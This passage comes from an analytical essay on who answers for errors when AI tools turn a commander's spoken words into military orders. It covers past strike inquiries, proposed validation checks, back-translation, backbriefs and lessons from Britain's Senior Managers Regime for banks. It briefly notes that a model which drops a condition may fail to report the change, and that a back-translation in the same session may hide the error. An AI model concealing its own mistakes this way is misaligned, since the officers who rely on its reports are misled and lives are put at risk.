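| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Removal from command, with reprimands and lesser measures for others | Sixteen people, including one general |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None | Nobody |
| Minab, 2026 | At least 157 | None announced | Findings unreleased |
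| Chinese ship, 2026 | 0 | None reported | Nobody named |

Penalties tended to be heavier when investigators could more easily show that a particular person had neglected a particular task, and they did not follow the number of deaths. The lieutenant in the Rother case, for example, had orders to write a list and did not. Only junior officers, a lieutenant and a captain, were court-martialed, while the one general in these cases received an administrative penalty. That gives Elish some support, but less than it might seem to, because May was a lieutenant colonel and faced much graver charges than Wang before the Air Force dropped them.

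In the cases where many people shared the work, no court convicted anyone, but the armed forces still imposed administrative penalties at Kunduz and after the shootdown. The survivors of the bridge order could reasonably expect to see reprimands at most, and only if an inquiry found that somebody had skipped a step.

Shared review may not be the reason officers go unpunished, because a German officer who clearly made the decision himself also avoided punishment. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike near Kunduz on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed many civilians, perhaps dozens. Prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed that only insurgents were present. The army took no disciplinary action, and he later became a general. Honest belief seems to protect a lone decision-maker about as well as it protects a committee.

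The evidence is also thin. Six cases, all American, are too few to show how often any given outcome occurs, and they became famous partly because they were so deadly or embarrassing. The table leaves out errors that a unit dealt with quietly, through a poor appraisal or a cancelled promotion. The punishments in it get lighter over time, which could mean that the armed forces have become more lenient, but the last two cases are recent and someone may yet be punished.

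Secrecy makes these investigations harder to check. The military published the Kunduz report with many passages blacked out, kept the Kabul review classified at first, and has not released the one on Minab. Two researchers writing in Just Security describe a study of files from more than 200 military investigations into civilian harm, which Central Command released in response to freedom of information requests. They found numerous shortcomings even in these public files. An inquiry that overlooks a failure will also overlook the person responsible, so the small number of penalties may partly reflect weak inquiries. Milley's verdict on the Kabul strike might well have stood if reporters had not gone to the house.

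## Assigning responsibility before an order is issued

An inquiry into the bridge order would find no skipped check like those at Kunduz, because nobody had the job of comparing the order with the commander's words. People who disagree about whether to blame the signer, the reviewers or the organisation could still agree to assign that job to a particular officer before planning starts.

### Names and records

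The captains who used AI at Fort Polk want brigades to name a validator for each class of product, keep a single authoritative version of each document and track its changes. Writing for the Modern War Institute, they argue that a brigade is worse off adopting AI without these arrangements than not adopting it.

Naming a validator settles who answers for a document but not what the check involves. In the bridge order, the changed sentence would be in the coordinating instructions, so the validator of the basic order would answer for it. But if that validator were the operations officer, "validating" might mean looking up 0300 in the timetable and approving it again.

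The comparison check therefore needs an owner and a definition. The best owner is someone who heard the commander speak. That officer would go through the commander's words, find each condition and ask what the gunners would do under each version if the convoy ran late. A second officer could repeat the check, ideally without seeing the first officer's verdict, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. The owner must read both languages to check the version in the ally's language. If the headquarters has no linguist, an ally's liaison officer who reads English might do that check.

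The owner also needs a reliable original, so a headquarters should keep the sound recording as well as the transcript. Transcription software can get words wrong, and if the mistake had started there, the order would have matched the transcript. The staff should also save every AI draft, the instructions they gave the tool and the version they used, since investigators may not be able to reproduce the mistake with a later version. These records would show whether the software changed the condition, an officer changed it while editing, or the commander gave a fixed time later in the discussion, though they would not have stopped the guns by themselves. The headquarters would have to protect them because they would also be valuable to an enemy.

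Software could mark only the conditions, negatives, numbers and times in an order and show the commander's words beside each. The operations officer would then have seen "until the medical convoy is across" next to "from 0300". This would be more useful than marking every word the AI changed, because a tool that turns twenty minutes of talk into a formatted order rewrites nearly everything, and marks would cover the page. A separate program should do the marking, because a model that drops a condition may also fail to report the change. Even then, reviewers may assume that unmarked text is safe.

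### Asking for the order back

The value of a back-translation to a commander who cannot read the ally's language depends on how the staff produce it. Researchers who translate questionnaires have long used back-translation, normally with a second translator who has not seen the original. The same precaution makes sense with AI. If the staff ask for the back-translation in the session that produced the translation, the model still has the commander's original sentence and may restore the "until" that its translation lost. A different tool that receives only the translation would be less likely to hide the mistake.

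The Fort Polk brigade used a method that could have caught the problem in the English version of the bridge order. Its executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Asking what would happen if the convoy were thirty minutes late would have revealed the problem.

In a backbrief, subordinates tell the commander how they understood the order and how they plan to carry it out. Like the Marines' confirmation brief, a backbrief can miss a mistake in the order if subordinates only repeat the text. The commander would learn more by asking what the guns will do at 0300 if the ambulances are still on the bridge, because the answer "We fire" would reveal the mistake.

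If an allied artillery officer who speaks English gives a backbrief, the backbrief is also a human back-translation by someone who will act on the order. This check is weaker if the same AI interprets the conversation, since the AI could change the meaning again. A drone cannot give a backbrief, but its software could show the operator what the drone will do if a condition is not met.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

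British banks have worked under a system of named responsibility, the Senior Managers Regime, since 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out the parts of the business they answer for. According to the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), statements that read like generic job descriptions are not good enough, and 300 words should usually be enough to describe each responsibility. Managers can generally share a responsibility but not split it, so each is accountable for all of it. If two officers shared the comparison check on these terms, neither could claim that only the other was responsible for the fire paragraph.

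A firm's breach does not automatically make its managers guilty. Under the "duty of responsibility", the regulator must show that the manager was responsible for the activity where the breach occurred and did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The PRA has committed not to judge with hindsight. It may consider what the manager knew or should have known, what else the manager could have done at the time, and whether the manager delegated work properly and monitored it. Minutes, emails and telephone recordings can serve as evidence.

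The case closest to the bridge order concerns TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 it switched to a new computer system that a sister company had built. The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch services broke down, and the bank did not return to normal until December, according to the Bank of England.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, assured the board that the supplier was ready. He relied on a letter in which the supplier expressed confidence and referred to assurances from its subcontractors. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) found that those assurances were partly statements of intention, that the supplier wrote the letter before some tests were complete, and that Abarca had not checked whether the supplier had examined the assurances critically. His statement of responsibilities helped establish that he was responsible for the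 matter. The regulator fined him £81,620, after a discount for settling.

A commander who asks whether everyone has reviewed an order, and hears "yes" five times, is in a similar position to Abarca. The answers may be honest, but the commander still has to find out what each reviewer checked. The commander may have less time to do so than Abarca, who had more than two weeks between the letter and the move.

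Regulators have punished few people under the regime. By April 2022 only two senior managers had received a fine or public censure, according to FCA figures quoted by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Abarca's fine came a year later. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* counted a later fine as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules. Abarca's case also rested on those rules, not on the duty of responsibility. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) reports that the industry is still waiting for an instructive case on that duty, and that regulators acknowledge the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of penalties.

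That may be true, but a small number of fines is weak evidence for it. Managers may have become more careful, or regulators may seldom investigate them. Linklaters notes that the FCA relies mainly on firms to hold their managers accountable.

The UK's Senior Managers & Certification Regime also covers less senior staff, whom firms must certify as fit for their jobs every year. Several respondents quoted in the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) said that the certificate had become a formality. In October 2026 regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people while keeping the duty of responsibility for senior managers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). An army's sign-offs could become a formality too, so one officer assigned a specific check is likely to do more good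 than five reviewers who each sign an extra form.

### Creating a scapegoat

Naming an officer can make matters worse. If the brigade assigns a captain the comparison check but doesn't provide the recording, the time or the authority to stop the order, it has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

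The banking rules offer a partial answer. The PRA expects the holder of a senior post to be the most senior person responsible for that area, and does not let a firm name a subordinate instead. In a brigade, the captain would be responsible for doing the comparison and the chief of staff for making it possible. The captain would also need the power to hold the order until someone resolved any discrepancy. If only the commander could overrule the captain, and the staff recorded the decision, an inquiry could distinguish a missed error from a warning that the commander rejected.

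An officer may have little choice about taking on an extra duty, whereas bankers choose senior posts and are well paid for them. This is a reason for an army to be stricter than a bank about the conditions for assigning responsibility.

### Fear of reporting

People who expect punishment may hide their mistakes. Suppose the captain approves two faulty orders, then discovers that the tool mistranslates conditions as times. Reporting the fault would protect other brigades, but the captain would also have to admit missing it twice.

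Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's approach clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 American authorities set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

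Safety specialists call the wider approach "just culture". European Union law defines it as not punishing people for actions and decisions that fit their training and experience, but not tolerating gross negligence or deliberate violations. It is therefore compatible with naming an officer. A captain who compared the texts carefully and missed the change should be able to report the mistake without being punished, but one who signed for a comparison that never took place should not have that protection. Someone outside the brigade should decide the difficult cases between these, because a captain may not trust the chief of staff, who designed the review, to do so.

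Naming who is responsible can also protect people who report problems. James Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received the first fine under the Senior Managers Regime, £642,430, for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank (Brearley, in *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing case*).

In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would also need reports from officers who caught a changed condition before it did harm.

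### The cost in time

Armies adopt these tools partly to save time, and every check uses up some of the time saved. A brigade commander whose unit trained at Fort Polk in April 2026 told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI could speed up orders, so that subordinate units had their plans and defences ready much sooner. The extra time may make those units safer.

The Modern War Institute captains' brigade took twenty-three hours to produce each order, so a ten-minute comparison would take less than one percent of that time. The captains say the main benefit of AI is that it gives the commander and staff time to think, and checking whether the order still means what the commander intended seems a good use of that time. But ten minutes is 11 percent of the ninety minutes that the Marines' fastest timetable allows for writing and approving an order.

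A hurried staff could compare only the lines that release or withhold fire near friendly troops or civilians. Or they could copy the commander's wording for those lines into the order word for word, without using the AI. Copying would have saved the convoy in the English version with almost no extra work. It would not help with an order in an ally's language, because a person or a machine would still have to translate it.

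### When it is fair to hold the named officer accountable

It is fair to blame an officer for the missing comparison if:

- the officer knew before planning began that the check was theirs and what it involved;
- the officer had the original order and could understand both versions, personally or through someone reliable;
- the timetable left enough time for the check;
- the officer could hold the order;
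- the army had passed on the tool's known faults and any conditions that the legal review had set.

Even then, the officer should answer for how they did the check, given what they could see that night, and not simply for the deaths. An officer who compares carefully and still misses a change owes the families an explanation but does not deserve punishment.

If one of the conditions was missing, the inquiry should question whoever could have provided it. The chief of staff would answer for a timetable that left no time for the check, and the ministry for not disclosing a fault it knew about. In the version with no linguist and no liaison officer, the brigade may have nobody it could fairly name. The commander would then have to decide whether a back-translation and a backbrief were enough to justify firing, and would answer for that decision.
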